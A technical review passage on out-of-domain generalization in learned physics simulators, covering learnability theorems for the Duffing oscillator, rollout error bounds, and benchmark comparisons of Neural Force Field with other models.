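Training favours some of the candidate laws over others. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Outside the training range, the predictions of such a network soon follow a straight line in any direction away from the origin. If the true law is linear and the training data extend in every direction, the network recovers the law everywhere. In the paper's experiments, extrapolation was much worse when one input was held constant during training, as gravity is when it has the same value in all the training data. The proofs cover extremely wide two-layer networks, but networks of other depths and widths produced the same straight lines.

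Linear extrapolation works poorly for gravity between bodies. An inverse-square attraction that equals 1 at distance 1 falls to 0.11 at distance 3, where its slope is −0.074. A network that was trained only on distances up to 3 and continued along that slope would predict no attraction at 4.5 and repulsion beyond. The force network inside a structured model can make this mistake as easily as a transition decoder can. To fix this, Xu and colleagues propose putting the right nonlinearity into the architecture or the inputs. If the network receives $1/r^2$ instead of $r$, for example, it only has to learn a linear function. They proved a simplified case for graph networks, the family that includes the interaction network, and supported the idea with experiments on three tasks, one of them an N-body problem. Even training data in which a parameter varies do not always determine that parameter's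 effect, as Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) show in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*.

### A ball between two wells

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, turned the underdetermination argument into theorems. One of their main examples is the Duffing oscillator,

$$\dot x=v,\qquad \dot v=x-0.1x^3-0.5v.$$

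This describes a ball of unit mass that rolls with friction along a track with two wells, at $x\approx-3.16$ and $x\approx 3.16$, and a ridge between them at $x=0$. Near the ridge, the term $x$ pushes the ball outwards, and further out the cubic term pushes it back. Almost every ball ends up at rest in one of the wells. Such a long-run state is an *attractor*, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its *basin of attraction*. A state includes the velocity, so a ball that starts in the left-hand well can belong to the right-hand basin if it moves fast enough to clear the ridge.

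Göring and colleagues treat each basin as a separate domain. They train a model on trajectories from one basin and test whether it also predicts the motion in the other. Because squared error is a poor measure in chaotic systems, they replace it with two others. Their statistical error compares how much time the true and predicted trajectories spend in each part of the state space. Their topological error is the share of starting states from which the model settles into the wrong kind of long-run behaviour, or into the right kind in the wrong place. If a model misses one attractor entirely, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin.

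In their terms, a learning problem consists of the training data and a class of candidate models. The problem is *strictly learnable* if every candidate with zero error in the training basins also has zero error in the unseen basins.

### When one trajectory is enough

One theorem concerns models that assemble the law of motion from a fixed list of terms, called a library. For the ball, the library might contain all products of $x$ and $v$ up to third degree:

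$$\dot v=\theta_1+\theta_2x+\theta_3v+\theta_4x^2+\theta_5xv+\dots$$

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a well-known method of this type. It estimates the coefficients $\theta_i$ from data and sets most of them to zero. Göring and colleagues proved that if the library contains the right terms, one suitable trajectory from one basin makes the problem strictly learnable, because the trajectory determines every coefficient and the coefficients determine the motion everywhere.

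A trajectory is suitable if the only combination of library terms that equals zero all along it is the one with all coefficients zero. To see why, suppose two sets of coefficients both reproduce the recorded motion. Subtracting one law from the other leaves a combination of library terms that is zero at every point of the trajectory. The coefficients of that combination must then all be zero, so the two sets are identical.

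A frictionless mass on a spring fails this condition. With suitable units its path satisfies $x^2+v^2=1$, so adding a multiple of $x^2+v^2-1$ to the law doesn't change the fit. Göring and colleagues point out that every trajectory fails in the same way in systems such as the harmonic oscillator, whose conserved energy is an algebraic function of the state. Recordings at two different energies would remove the ambiguity for a cubic library, because a polynomial that vanishes on two such circles has at least degree four. Friction also removes it. The Duffing ball spirals into its well in the plane of $x$ and $v$, crossing any line through the resting point infinitely many times, and only the zero polynomial vanishes along such a spiral.

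SINDy recovered both wells from data in one basin when its library included cubic terms. Without them, it found a law that was correct only locally. A Taylor expansion around the right-hand well shows how such a law can fail elsewhere. To second order, the force there is about $-2u-0.95u^2$, where $u=x-3.16$. This approximation describes small swings well but puts the ridge at $x=1.05$ instead of 0. To the left of that point, the approximate force pushes the ball leftwards increasingly hard, so there is no second well and the ball runs off to infinity.

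Under the theorem, the main difficulty is therefore choosing the library rather than obtaining the right data. Göring and colleagues note that a library that cannot fit even the training basin is probably missing a term, and that a very large library makes the problem underdetermined again. They add that SINDy fails on many recordings of complex real systems.

### When no amount of data is enough

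The companion theorem drops the library and allows any smooth law of motion. Then the problem is not strictly learnable, and infinitely many laws fit one basin perfectly while failing in another. The proof constructs them. Let $f$ be the true law, and choose a patch of states inside the unseen basin. Let $s$ be a different law, one that pulls the ball towards a new resting point in the patch. The altered law is

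$$g=f+\Lambda\,(s-f),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a smooth function that equals 1 in the core of the patch and 0 outside it. No trajectory in the training basin ever enters the patch, because a ball that did so would belong to the other basin. The altered law therefore has zero training error under any loss function and with any quantity of data from that basin. Moving the new resting point produces infinitely many such laws.

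The same construction works for models with second-order structure, although the paper does not treat them separately. The construction then keeps $\dot x=v$ and alters only the acceleration inside the patch. A model that integrates an arbitrary learned force is therefore no more strictly learnable than a plain neural ODE.

A tighter restriction on the force does help. Suppose the model must have the form $\dot v=F(x)-\gamma v$, where $F$ is an unknown function of position alone and $\gamma$ is an unknown friction constant. A ball that crosses the left-hand well quickly on its way to the right-hand one then gives information about $F$ along the whole stretch it crosses, and repeated passes over the same place at different speeds separate $F$ from $\gamma$. Together, $F$ and $\gamma$ determine how slow balls move in the left-hand well, even though the training data contain none there. The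 improvement in this example comes from assuming that the push from the track does not depend on speed. Integration alone does not supply that assumption, and Neural Force Field does not make it, since its force network receives velocities as well as positions.

### Why training misses the general solution

Strict learnability is a worst-case notion, because a single bad candidate is enough to rule it out. It leaves open how often training picks a bad one. Göring and colleagues therefore also define a learnability distribution, which records how test error varies among all the parameter settings that fit the training basin perfectly. To see what happens in practice, they trained three kinds of model on four Duffing trajectories from one basin:

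- a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state at fixed time steps;
- a reservoir computer, whose recurrent connections are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only a linear output layer;
- a neural ODE without second-order structure.

Göring and colleagues repeated the training 50 times for each method. The models matched the training trajectories but failed to reproduce the other well. A lack of capacity cannot explain this, because the same three architectures learned both wells from data that covered both. A lack of data from the first basin cannot explain it either, because the recurrent network's error over the whole state space levelled off at a high value as the amount of that data increased. The neural ODE failed too, so modelling in continuous time is not enough by itself.

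The researchers looked for causes mainly in the recurrent network. With the usual small random starting weights, every network they examined had a single resting state before training, which biased it towards one well. Larger starting weights gave richer dynamics but made training almost impossible.

Göring and colleagues then tested whether networks that already had the general solution would keep it. They took 20 networks that predicted both basins well and retrained each of them 20 times on data from one basin only. The error in that basin hardly changed, while the error in the other rose about 20-fold.

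The shape of the loss around the general solutions may explain this. These solutions are *saddles*, points from which the loss rises in some directions of parameter space and falls in others. Göring and colleagues counted the directions for five of the networks. With data from both basins, the loss curved upwards in 172 of 504 directions on average and was flat in 182. With data from one basin, it curved upwards in only 103 and was flat in 311. The data barely constrain changes to the weights along flat directions, so removing a basin makes it much easier for the weights to drift away from a general solution.

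Solutions that handle both basins also lie in narrower valleys of the loss than solutions that handle only one. Göring and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights before the loss on a shared trajectory rose by 5 percent, and found that the distance was smaller on average for networks trained on both basins. Gradient descent tends to settle in wide valleys, which usually helps generalization but here hinders it. This part of the explanation is less certain than the retraining result, because a saddle has no well-defined width and researchers dispute how closely width and generalization are linked.

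### An unstructured model that finds the second well

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, obtained the opposite result on the same oscillator with the same constants. They trained a reservoir computer with 75 nodes on ten trajectories from one basin. The trained model recovered the second well in the correct position and predicted which well a ball would end up in, with most errors near the boundary between the basins.

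The outcome depended on the range of starting states. When the training trajectories started with positions and velocities between about −7 and 7, or in a wider range, a model trained on one basin did as well as one trained on both. With a range of −4 to 4, it missed the second well and predicted a false resting point at $x\approx1.11$. Adding trajectories did not make up for a narrow range. This fits the argument about $F(x)$ above, because balls that start far out cross both wells before they settle. However, a reservoir computer has no built-in rule separating force from friction.

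A harder test used a pendulum that swings above three magnets and comes to rest over one of them. After training on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet, a reservoir of 2,500 nodes predicted the correct magnet 67 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for guessing the nearest magnet.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which proves that bad models exist but not that training must find one. Norton and colleagues stress that the motion in one region doesn't determine the motion elsewhere, so the model must have some inductive bias. They suggest a preference for small output weights, which may favour simple laws. Göring and colleagues trained their reservoir computer on four trajectories and started each prediction from one observation, whereas Norton and colleagues used ten of each. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show which change led to the different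 results.

The theorems also apply less directly to the tasks used to test Neural Force Field. The N-body task has no friction, so its orbits don't settle into attractors, and a PHYRE scene with a new layout is a different system from the training scenes, not another basin of the same one. The construction in the proof still applies, so a model can behave arbitrarily wherever neither the data nor its own structure constrains it.

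### How small errors grow over a rollout

A model can also fail on long predictions when its law is almost right. Let $E_n$ be the gap between the true and predicted states after $n$ steps, and let $e$ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct input. Let $L$ be the growth factor, the most by which one step of the true dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. The gap after the next step has two sources, the old gap, which the dynamics stretch by at most $L$, and a new error of at most $e$:

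$$E_{n+1}\le L\,E_n+e.$$

Starting from $E_0=0$, this gives $E_1\le e$, then $E_2\le e(1+L)$, and in general

$$E_n\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1})=e\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}\qquad(L\neq1).$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this type for models that predict probabilities, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the version used here. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes three cases. Errors stay bounded if $L$ is below 1, grow at most in proportion to the number of steps if $L$ equals 1, and can grow geometrically if $L$ is above 1. For a one-step error of 0.001, the bounds are:

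| Growth factor $L$ | After 50 steps | After 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1.02 | 0.085 | 0.925 |

In the last row, tripling the horizon from 50 to 150 steps makes the bound eleven times as large. The N-body task uses the same two horizons, so a much larger error at 150 steps does not necessarily mean that the model has learned a bad law.

Errors in predicting the Duffing ball's motion grow in some places and shrink in others. At the top of the ridge, the distance between nearby trajectories grows by about 2 percent every 0.025 units of time, and at the bottom of a well the trajectories converge. An error near the ridge can send the predicted ball into the wrong well, where it stays. In one of Norton and colleagues' examples, the predicted trajectory was almost indistinguishable from the true one for about 500 steps, then diverged from it as the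 ball approached the ridge.

Taking smaller steps does not make this problem worse. If the learned rate of change is off by $\delta$, a step of length $h$ adds an error of about $h\delta$, and the growth factor is about $1+\lambda h$ for some constant $\lambda$. Over a total time $T$, the bound is then close to $(\delta/\lambda)(e^{\lambda T}-1)$, where $e$ now stands for the base of natural logarithms. This bound does not depend on $h$, so a force model that takes 40 small steps between frames does not accumulate more error by taking so many.

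The bound depends on two conditions that may not hold in new scenarios. First, the one-step error must stay below $e$ at every state the rollout visits, including states it reaches only because of the model's own mistakes. An error measured on training scenes does not guarantee this in a new layout. Second, the growth factor must be finite. An arbitrarily small difference in position can determine whether a ball clips the corner of a block or just misses it, which can change the outcome completely, and the bound is then no longer useful.

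### New combinations of familiar parts

Many tests of transfer rearrange familiar objects without introducing new ones, and for these, theory is more encouraging. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a sufficient condition. Suppose that the next value of each quantity depends on only a few local inputs and on the current regime, such as free flight or contact. A ball's next velocity might depend only on its own state and on whatever it touches. Suppose also that the model has the same decomposition, that it has learned each local rule to within an error $\epsilon_k$ on the training data, and that every local input in the test also occurred in training. Then the error of one step in a new scene is at most

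$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2+\epsilon_2^2+\dots+\epsilon_K^2}.$$

With four quantities and an error of 0.01 in each, the bound is 0.02, however unfamiliar the scene is as a whole. But the condition on local inputs can fail even when every part of the scene is familiar. If a test game joins a familiar ramp to a familiar seesaw, for example, the ball may hit the seesaw faster than any ball did in training.

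Nam and colleagues present the result as an illustration, since it assumes that training has already identified the right local rules and regimes. Their experiments show that identifying them is hard. In one training task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and it always moves towards the block when far from it. A model can fit such data by predicting that the agent will move towards the block, ignoring the agent's actual command. One image-based model reached its goals in 85 percent of trials on this task but only 27 percent on a variant where the agent has to avoid the block.

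Poor vision explains only part of the failure. A transformer that received the true positions solved the avoidance task every time, but on a variant with contact its success fell from 93 to 71 percent. Its one-step prediction error on that variant rose more than 400-fold, though from a tiny value. Across the benchmark, models often transferred free motion to new combinations but had much more difficulty with contact.

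With the right structure, a learner can need much less data. In the setting of *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024), the number of training examples can grow with the sum of the numbers of components instead of their product, so 20 kinds of ball and 30 kinds of surface would take on the order of 50 examples instead of 600. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteed generalization to new combinations. The model's computation must match the true hierarchy of parts, and each internal representation must carry what its part of the task requires and nothing redundant. *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (2024) gives a no-free-lunch theorem, under which no single method solves all such problems.

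These results concern guarantees, and an unstructured learner can still succeed without one, as the reservoir computer did. A guarantee can also depend partly on the data. Xu and colleagues' linear case needs no special architecture, only a linear law and training data in every direction. Lippl (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed simpler learners whose inputs are already separated into components. Even these learners can fail on new combinations if the training data are biased, either because they partly memorize the training examples or because they learn a shortcut. Deep networks behaved as the theory predicted. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models lost 27 to 95 percent in accuracy on unseen combinations, and that enlarging the training set was not enough to fix this but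 a greater variety of concepts helped.

A model can also score well on new combinations without combining what it has learned. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested networks on chains of simple operations, such as sorting and filtering a list. Some chains always give the same answer as others. For example, sorting a list before picking its most common entry does not change the result. When the training and test sets overlapped in this way, models that mapped the input directly to the answer appeared to generalize, and the degree of overlap strongly predicted their scores. I-PHYRE's noisy games, which add distracting blocks to the training games, may have a similar weakness. If the ball never touches an added block, it follows the same path as in the training game, and a model can predict that path without combining anything.

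## Head-to-head comparisons in simulated worlds

Theory cannot predict how well a particular model will transfer after training, but researchers can measure this by training several models on recordings from the same simulator and comparing their errors in new scenes. Li and colleagues did this in the Neural Force Field paper (ICLR 2026), using 100 training trajectories for I-PHYRE and 200 for the N-body task. For PHYRE, they trained on 12,000 trajectories and compared their model's score with published scores.

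Two of the baselines for I-PHYRE and the N-body task, the interaction network and SlotFormer, are transition decoders. The third, SEGNO (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), is a structured model. It learns an acceleration for each object and integrates it twice, as Neural Force Field does, so integration alone cannot explain any advantage Neural Force Field has over it. SEGNO is also *equivariant*, so shifting, rotating or reflecting the scene changes the prediction in the same way.

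The cross-scenario errors (RMSE, lower is better) were:

| Model | How it predicts motion | I-PHYRE | N-body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Force Field | Integrates a learned force | 0.131 | 1.226 |
| Interaction network | Decodes the next state | 0.194 | 6.942 |
| SlotFormer | Decodes the next state | 0.206 | 2.533 |
| SEGNO | Integrates a learned acceleration | 0.314 | 2.759 |

Neural Force Field has the lowest error on both tasks. Its error is about a third below the interaction network's on I-PHYRE and about half of SlotFormer's on the N-body task. SEGNO is also a structured model, but it does worse than both decoders on I-PHYRE and slightly worse than SlotFormer on the N-body task. Integrating a learned acceleration, as SEGNO does, is therefore not enough to make a model transfer well.

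Of the two structured models, SEGNO has the lower error on familiar N-body scenes, at 0.079 against 0.097 for Neural Force Field. On the cross-scenario test, which uses seven or nine bodies, SEGNO's error is about 35 times as high and Neural Force Field's about 13 times, so choosing the model that is more accurate on familiar scenes would mean choosing the less accurate one for this test.

Neural Force Field degrades less than the other models on this test, but it does not predict the paths accurately. The bodies start between 1 and 5 units from the centre, so its RMSE of 1.226, the lowest on this test, exceeds the radius of the smallest starting orbit. The interaction network's error of 6.942 exceeds even the largest starting distance. That would fit the earlier suggestion that its decoder responds arbitrarily to summed effects from many neighbours, although the longer horizon and wider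 starting distances could also contribute.

The training sets are also far smaller than the decoders' designers intended. Battaglia and colleagues trained the original interaction network on a million pairs of successive moments, whereas 200 trajectories of 50 steps contain fewer than 10,000 such pairs. The results are therefore evidence about learning from few examples. A decoder trained on a hundred times more data might transfer better.

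### Why SEGNO suits orbits better than blocks

SEGNO's equations suggest why it does well on familiar orbits and badly on I-PHYRE. As Liu and colleagues define it, the learned acceleration depends on the current positions and on fixed properties of the objects, but not on their current velocities:

$$\ddot q=f_\theta(q,h).$$

The assumption that force depends only on position is correct for gravity, and it rules out many wrong laws that would also fit the training data. But it is wrong for friction, which pushes a ball left when it slides right and right when it slides left. A force that depends only on position can't do both at the same position. The assumption also fails for bounces that lose energy. If the floor's force depends only on the ball's height, it is the same at each height on the way down and on the way up, so the ball leaves as fast as it arrived.

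Equivariance can also prevent a model from predicting the effect of gravity. If a single ball is at rest in empty space, rotating the scene around the ball doesn't change the model's input, so the predicted acceleration must also stay the same under every rotation. Only zero acceleration meets this condition, so the model predicts that the ball will stay still even though gravity pulls it down. Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in recordings of human walking by giving the model each joint's height as an extra input.

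Neural Force Field, whose force network receives velocities and positions, has neither restriction. That freedom may somewhat reduce its accuracy on familiar orbits, where SEGNO's assumptions are right. This explanation is based only on the equations, and confirming it would require an experiment with a velocity-dependent version of SEGNO.

### Physical properties that the tests barely vary

All objects in I-PHYRE have the same mass in these experiments, and friction and elasticity never change, so dividing the force by the mass only rescales the network's output. A model could do equally well without separating force from mass, so the I-PHYRE result cannot show that Neural Force Field would handle a heavier ball or a more slippery ramp.

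The N-body task does vary the masses, but the orbiting masses have little influence on the answer. If a body of mass $m$ orbits a central mass $M$ at distance $r$, its acceleration is

$$a=\frac{F}{m}=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{GMm}{r^2}=\frac{GM}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is the strength of gravity. The orbiting body's own mass cancels and affects only its much weaker pull on the other small bodies. A model that ignored the orbiting masses would therefore lose little accuracy except in close encounters. The mass that matters is the central one, and its test values lie between the lowest and highest training values.

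The models also differ in what they receive as input. Neural Force Field gets object masks and initial velocities, while SlotFormer, as originally designed, must find the objects in video and infer their velocities by comparing frames. Perception can therefore account for part of any performance gap between two such models, and results on PHYRE show how large that part can be.

### PHYRE against a rival with far more data

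Li and colleagues compared Neural Force Field with RPIN (region proposal interaction network) on PHYRE. RPIN, introduced in *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2020), is a transition decoder that works from images. An image network first computes features for the whole scene. The model then cuts out the features inside each object's bounding box, which still contain information about nearby walls and ramps. A version of the interaction network predicts each object's next features, and small decoders use these to predict its position, size and outline.

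To choose an action, RPIN predicts the results of up to 10,000 ball placements. A classifier scores each placement from its predicted features at four moments, and the agent tries the placements in order of score.

Neural Force Field scored 49.22 AUCCESS points in the cross-template test, and RPIN scored 36.58. RPIN had trained on 3.2 million samples, about 270 times as many as Neural Force Field's 12,000 trajectories, so Neural Force Field's higher score cannot be due to more training data. However, both scores come from a single fold. Qi and colleagues published RPIN's scores on all ten folds, alongside those of DQN, a baseline from Bakhtin and colleagues that rates a placement from the first image without predicting any motion.

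| Fold | RPIN | DQN | RPIN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 36.6 | 31.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 43.0 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 37.1 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 47.2 | 44.4 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 38.2 | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 32.2 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 38.8 | 46.5 | −7.7 |

The scores for the fold used in Neural Force Field match those for fold 1 in this table. Fold 1 is RPIN's second-worst fold, which supports the description of it as hard. The 49.22 is not comparable with RPIN's ten-fold average of 42.2, because the average includes easier folds.

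The gap between two methods also depends on the fold. RPIN beats DQN by 5.4 points on average, but its lead ranges from 14.3 points on fold 4 to −7.7 on fold 9, where predicting the motion seems not to have helped. If the gap between Neural Force Field and RPIN varies as much, a 12.6-point lead on one fold makes a lead across all folds likely on average, but the size of that average lead is very uncertain.

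An experiment in the RPIN paper shows how much the input can matter. Qi and colleagues kept the dynamics network the same and changed only how the model encoded each object. One version blacked out everything outside the object's mask, so the encoding contained nothing about the surroundings. In scenes from unseen PHYRE templates, its squared error was 4.6 times that of the version with surroundings, or about 2.1 times in RMSE. On I-PHYRE, Li and colleagues found a smaller gap, with the interaction network's RMSE 1.5 times that of Neural Force Field. The tasks differ, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but a difference in inputs could produce a gap of that size.

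RPIN's results also show that a PHYRE score can fall much more than prediction accuracy. On fold 0, its squared prediction error, averaged over twice the training horizon, was about 50% higher on unseen templates than on familiar ones, while its AUCCESS fell from 85.5 to 50.9. Qi and colleagues trained separate versions for prediction and planning, so the two results are not exactly comparable. Still, some of the loss in score may come from the classifier, which has to recognize a solution in an unfamiliar layout even when the predicted motion is right. Similarly, some of Neural Force Field's lead may come from how its agent uses rollouts to make choices.

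A decoder can also predict fairly well when objects are added. After training on simulated billiards with three balls, RPIN's squared error was about 1.6 times as high with five balls as with three. This change is milder than the one in the N-body task, as was the interaction network's increase from six bodies to twelve, and billiard balls interact only when they touch.

### Planning over five rounds, and planning backwards

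Prediction errors matter to an agent only if they lead to bad choices, so Li and colleagues also used the models to play I-PHYRE, with five rounds per game. In each round, a planner simulates candidate schedules for removing blocks, then plays the most promising one in the game. In the version with refinement, the model also trains on the observed result before the next round.

Li and colleagues report that planning with the interaction network or SlotFormer was worse than removing blocks at random, but their detailed scores support this only for the versions without refinement. If a model's rollouts contained no information, using them to choose a schedule would work as well as choosing at random. To do worse, the model has to be wrong in a way that makes bad schedules look good, for example by letting the ball pass through a block that actually stops it. Because the planner looks for the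 best predicted outcome, it tends to choose schedules that look good only because of such errors. The refined versions did not fall below chance, so experience with the new game evidently corrected some of the errors.

The researchers compared the planning results with those of people who played the same games in the study by Li and colleagues that introduced the benchmark. The people had a lifetime of experience with falling objects, while the model had 100 trajectories. But the people also had to time every removal by hand, while the planner carried out its schedule exactly. These differences limit the comparison, because equal success rates would not mean that the people and the model had learned the same amount about physics.

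Neural Force Field can also plan backwards from the desired final state because its integration can run in reverse. It then needs one rollout instead of a search over many starting states.

This works best without friction. Suppose friction slows a ball at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. Running the simulation forwards for ten units shrinks an error in the ball's velocity by a factor of $e^{5}\approx148$, because fast and slow balls both come nearly to rest. Running it backwards multiplies the error by the same factor, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 1.5. Collisions that lose energy cause a similar problem, since many starting states end in the same resting position.

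A decoder can also run backwards in time, at least under gravity alone. If we reverse every velocity in the final state and predict forwards, the bodies retrace their paths. But bodies with escape speed mostly move outwards in the training data and fall inwards after the reversal, so the decoder may receive states unlike those it was trained on. The force model keeps the original velocities and only changes the sign of the time step, so its network receives the same outward-moving states as in a forward rollout.

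### Transfer to more balls without a learned force

The Neural Physics Engine, introduced in 2016, shows how much a model can gain from dividing a scene into objects and pairs. Chang and colleagues compared it with two other decoders in simulated worlds of bouncing balls, giving all three the states of the objects. The worlds had no gravity or friction, so the balls moved in straight lines between collisions. The No-Pairwise baseline encodes each neighbour separately and adds up the encodings before it relates a ball to its neighbours. The other baseline, an LSTM, is a recurrent network that reads the neighbours one after another.

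After training on worlds with three to five balls, the Neural Physics Engine predicted velocities in worlds with six to eight balls with a squared error about 3 to 10 times lower than the baselines'. Over 50-step rollouts, its predictions drifted gradually from the true paths, while the baselines' diverged wildly towards the end. It also transferred to new wall layouts, and its lead in predicting the direction of motion was greatest in rooms with obstacles in the middle.

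Chang and colleagues also used the same network to infer a ball's unknown mass from a collision. They ran the network with each of three possible masses and chose the one whose prediction best matched the observed motion. This identified the correct mass about 90 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing and only slightly more than that for the LSTM. The network did about as well with unfamiliar numbers of balls as with familiar ones.

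These comparisons are better controlled than those on PHYRE because every model gets the same inputs and training worlds. However, they are not few-shot. Chang and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories for each number of balls, whereas Neural Force Field used 100 in total for I-PHYRE.

The advantage also depended heavily on a built-in distance limit. The Neural Physics Engine considers only objects whose centres lie within 3.5 ball radii of the ball whose motion it is predicting. Each ball has a radius of 60 pixels and moves at most 60 pixels per step, so two balls can touch at the next step only if their centres are within four radii. When Chang and colleagues removed the limit, the model predicted no better than the baselines, although it still inferred masses better than the LSTM.

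When a network considers only nearby objects, a ball with two neighbours in reach poses the same problem whether the room contains three balls or eight. This rule suits collisions but would ruin predictions of gravity, which acts at any distance. Neural Force Field therefore also depends on someone choosing the right kind of neighbourhood. If a baseline has to learn which objects matter, that difference alone could produce a gap in how well the two models transfer to new scenarios.

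### Integration and symmetry with a fixed number of particles

Liu and colleagues tested SEGNO on systems of five particles that interact through either electric charge or gravity. Given the initial state, each model had to predict all positions after 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 simulator steps. The other models included EGNN, an equivariant graph network that also computes the acceleration inside SEGNO, as well as a plain graph network and a graph neural ODE, neither of which has built-in symmetry.

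The mean squared errors, in hundredths, for the shortest and longest horizons were:

| Model | Integrates? | Equivariant? | Charge, 1,000 | Charge, 2,000 | Gravity, 1,000 | Gravity, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | No | No | 1.077 | 10.591 | 1.400 | 10.508 |
| Graph neural ODE | Yes | No | 1.285 | 8.708 | 1.412 | 6.291 |
| EGNN | No | Yes | 0.711 | 6.836 | 0.766 | 9.039 |
| SEGNO | Yes | Yes | 0.433 | 4.285 | 0.338 | 4.017 |

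SEGNO has the lowest error in every column. Without symmetry, integration does not always help. After 1,000 steps, the plain graph network has lower error than the graph neural ODE on charged particles and nearly the same error under gravity. The ODE is clearly better only at the longer horizons. It has to produce the whole path between the two observed moments, and this constraint may become more useful as the path gets longer.

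Symmetry can matter as much as integration. The strongest baseline, which is equivariant like SEGNO but has no integrator, beat the graph neural ODE in all six tests. The baseline's errors after 2,000 steps were 5.972 for charge and 5.819 for gravity. Comparing SEGNO with a network that has neither equivariance nor an integrator would therefore overstate the benefit of integration.

SEGNO also had lower errors than competing models on simulated molecules of 42 to 370 atoms and on recordings of a person walking. At the longest prediction interval for walking, its squared error was 39 percent below that of the next best model. These results show better prediction over longer intervals, but in the particle experiments the number of bodies and the law of force stay the same from training to testing. Only the N-body test of Li and colleagues changes the number of bodies for SEGNO, and its performance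 dropped sharply there, which shows that a gain in accuracy within one scenario need not carry over to another.

### Learned energies outside the training range

In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) tested whether structured models still predict well when a system has more energy than in training. They compared a plain Hamiltonian network with their own version, LM-HNN, which adds up kinetic and potential energies from small parts of the system. For a chain of masses joined by springs, LM-HNN reuses the same learned functions along the chain instead of learning one energy function for the entire chain. The two other baselines also have physical structure, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether structured models beat unstructured ones.

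This comparison shows that building in Hamilton's equations is not sufficient for transfer. The researchers trained the models on a pendulum with energies from 0.05 to 4 and tested them at 6 and 8. They divided the squared error at the end of a rollout by the variance of the true motion, so an error of 1 is as large as the motion's spread. The plain Hamiltonian network had an error of about 0.00003 at familiar energies and 1.3 at the new ones, which makes its predictions there useless. LM-HNN's error stayed below one ten-millionth in both tests.

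The difference on the pendulum comes down to how each model handles momentum. The pendulum's energy is

$$H=\tfrac12p^2+(1-\cos q).$$

A pendulum with an energy of at most 4 never has a momentum above $\sqrt8\approx2.83$, but one with an energy of 8 reaches a momentum of 4 at the bottom of the swing. The angle changes at a rate of $\partial H/\partial p=p$, so the correct rate there is also 4. If a plain Hamiltonian network has learned the curve $\tfrac12p^2$ up to $p=2.83$ and continues it as a straight line, the slope stays at 2.83 and the predicted pendulum turns almost 30 percent too slowly at that point. The predicted motion still obeys Hamilton's equations and conserves the network's learned energy.

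LM-HNN avoids this problem because its kinetic energy has the fixed form $\tfrac12m^{-1}(q)p^2$. The network learns only the inverse mass $m^{-1}(q)$, which depends on the angle, and the test angles are all within the training range, so the formula transferred almost perfectly. On the spring chain, higher energies stretch the springs further than in training, so LM-HNN has to extrapolate the spring law it learned. Its error rose from 0.005 to 0.065, still far below the plain network's 1.8.

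At familiar energies, replacing LM-HNN's local functions with global ones multiplied its error on the chain by about 11, and removing the split between kinetic and potential energy multiplied it by about 8. Both modified models still obeyed Hamilton's equations, so the larger errors came from how they represented the energy.

The test conditions favour this kind of structure. The researchers used exact rates of change from the simulator as training targets, and none of the systems had friction. They also adapted the local functions to each system, for example by encoding angles as sines and cosines. They gave the plain Hamiltonian network the same inputs, so the angle encoding cannot explain LM-HNN's advantage over it. But someone modelling an unfamiliar machine may not know which parts interact or how the kinetic energy depends on momentum.

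### What a whole-model comparison can establish

Comparisons like these can show that one complete model beats another on a chosen test with a given amount of data, which may be enough to choose between the two in practice. The I-PHYRE and N-body results are a reason to try Neural Force Field on similar scenes when only a few hundred trajectories are available.

These head-to-head comparisons cannot show which component produced the advantage. Neural Force Field differs from the original interaction network in at least five ways: it outputs a force, combines the contributions of neighbours linearly, takes small steps between frames, trains on short rollouts instead of single steps, and can use object masks. If these five features could be switched on or off independently, there would be 32 possible models, and comparing the two originals would test only two of them. For example, the small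 steps might account for the entire gain on I-PHYRE, and the linear sum for the gain on the N-body task.

*Learning Physics-Grounded 4D Dynamics with Neural Gaussian Force Fields* (2026), the successor to Neural Force Field, changes even more at once. Its model takes ordinary images from several viewpoints, represents the scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs called Gaussians, predicts motion with a learned force field, and renders the result as video. It does not need ready-made masks, and it runs about a hundred times faster than earlier Gaussian-based simulators. The accompanying dataset contains more than 640,000 rendered videos. Strong results on new scenes would be useful evidence that force fields can work with realistic inputs, but they would not independently replicate the few-shot result, because the successor comes from the same group and trains on far more data.

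## Ablation studies: which part of the structure improves transfer

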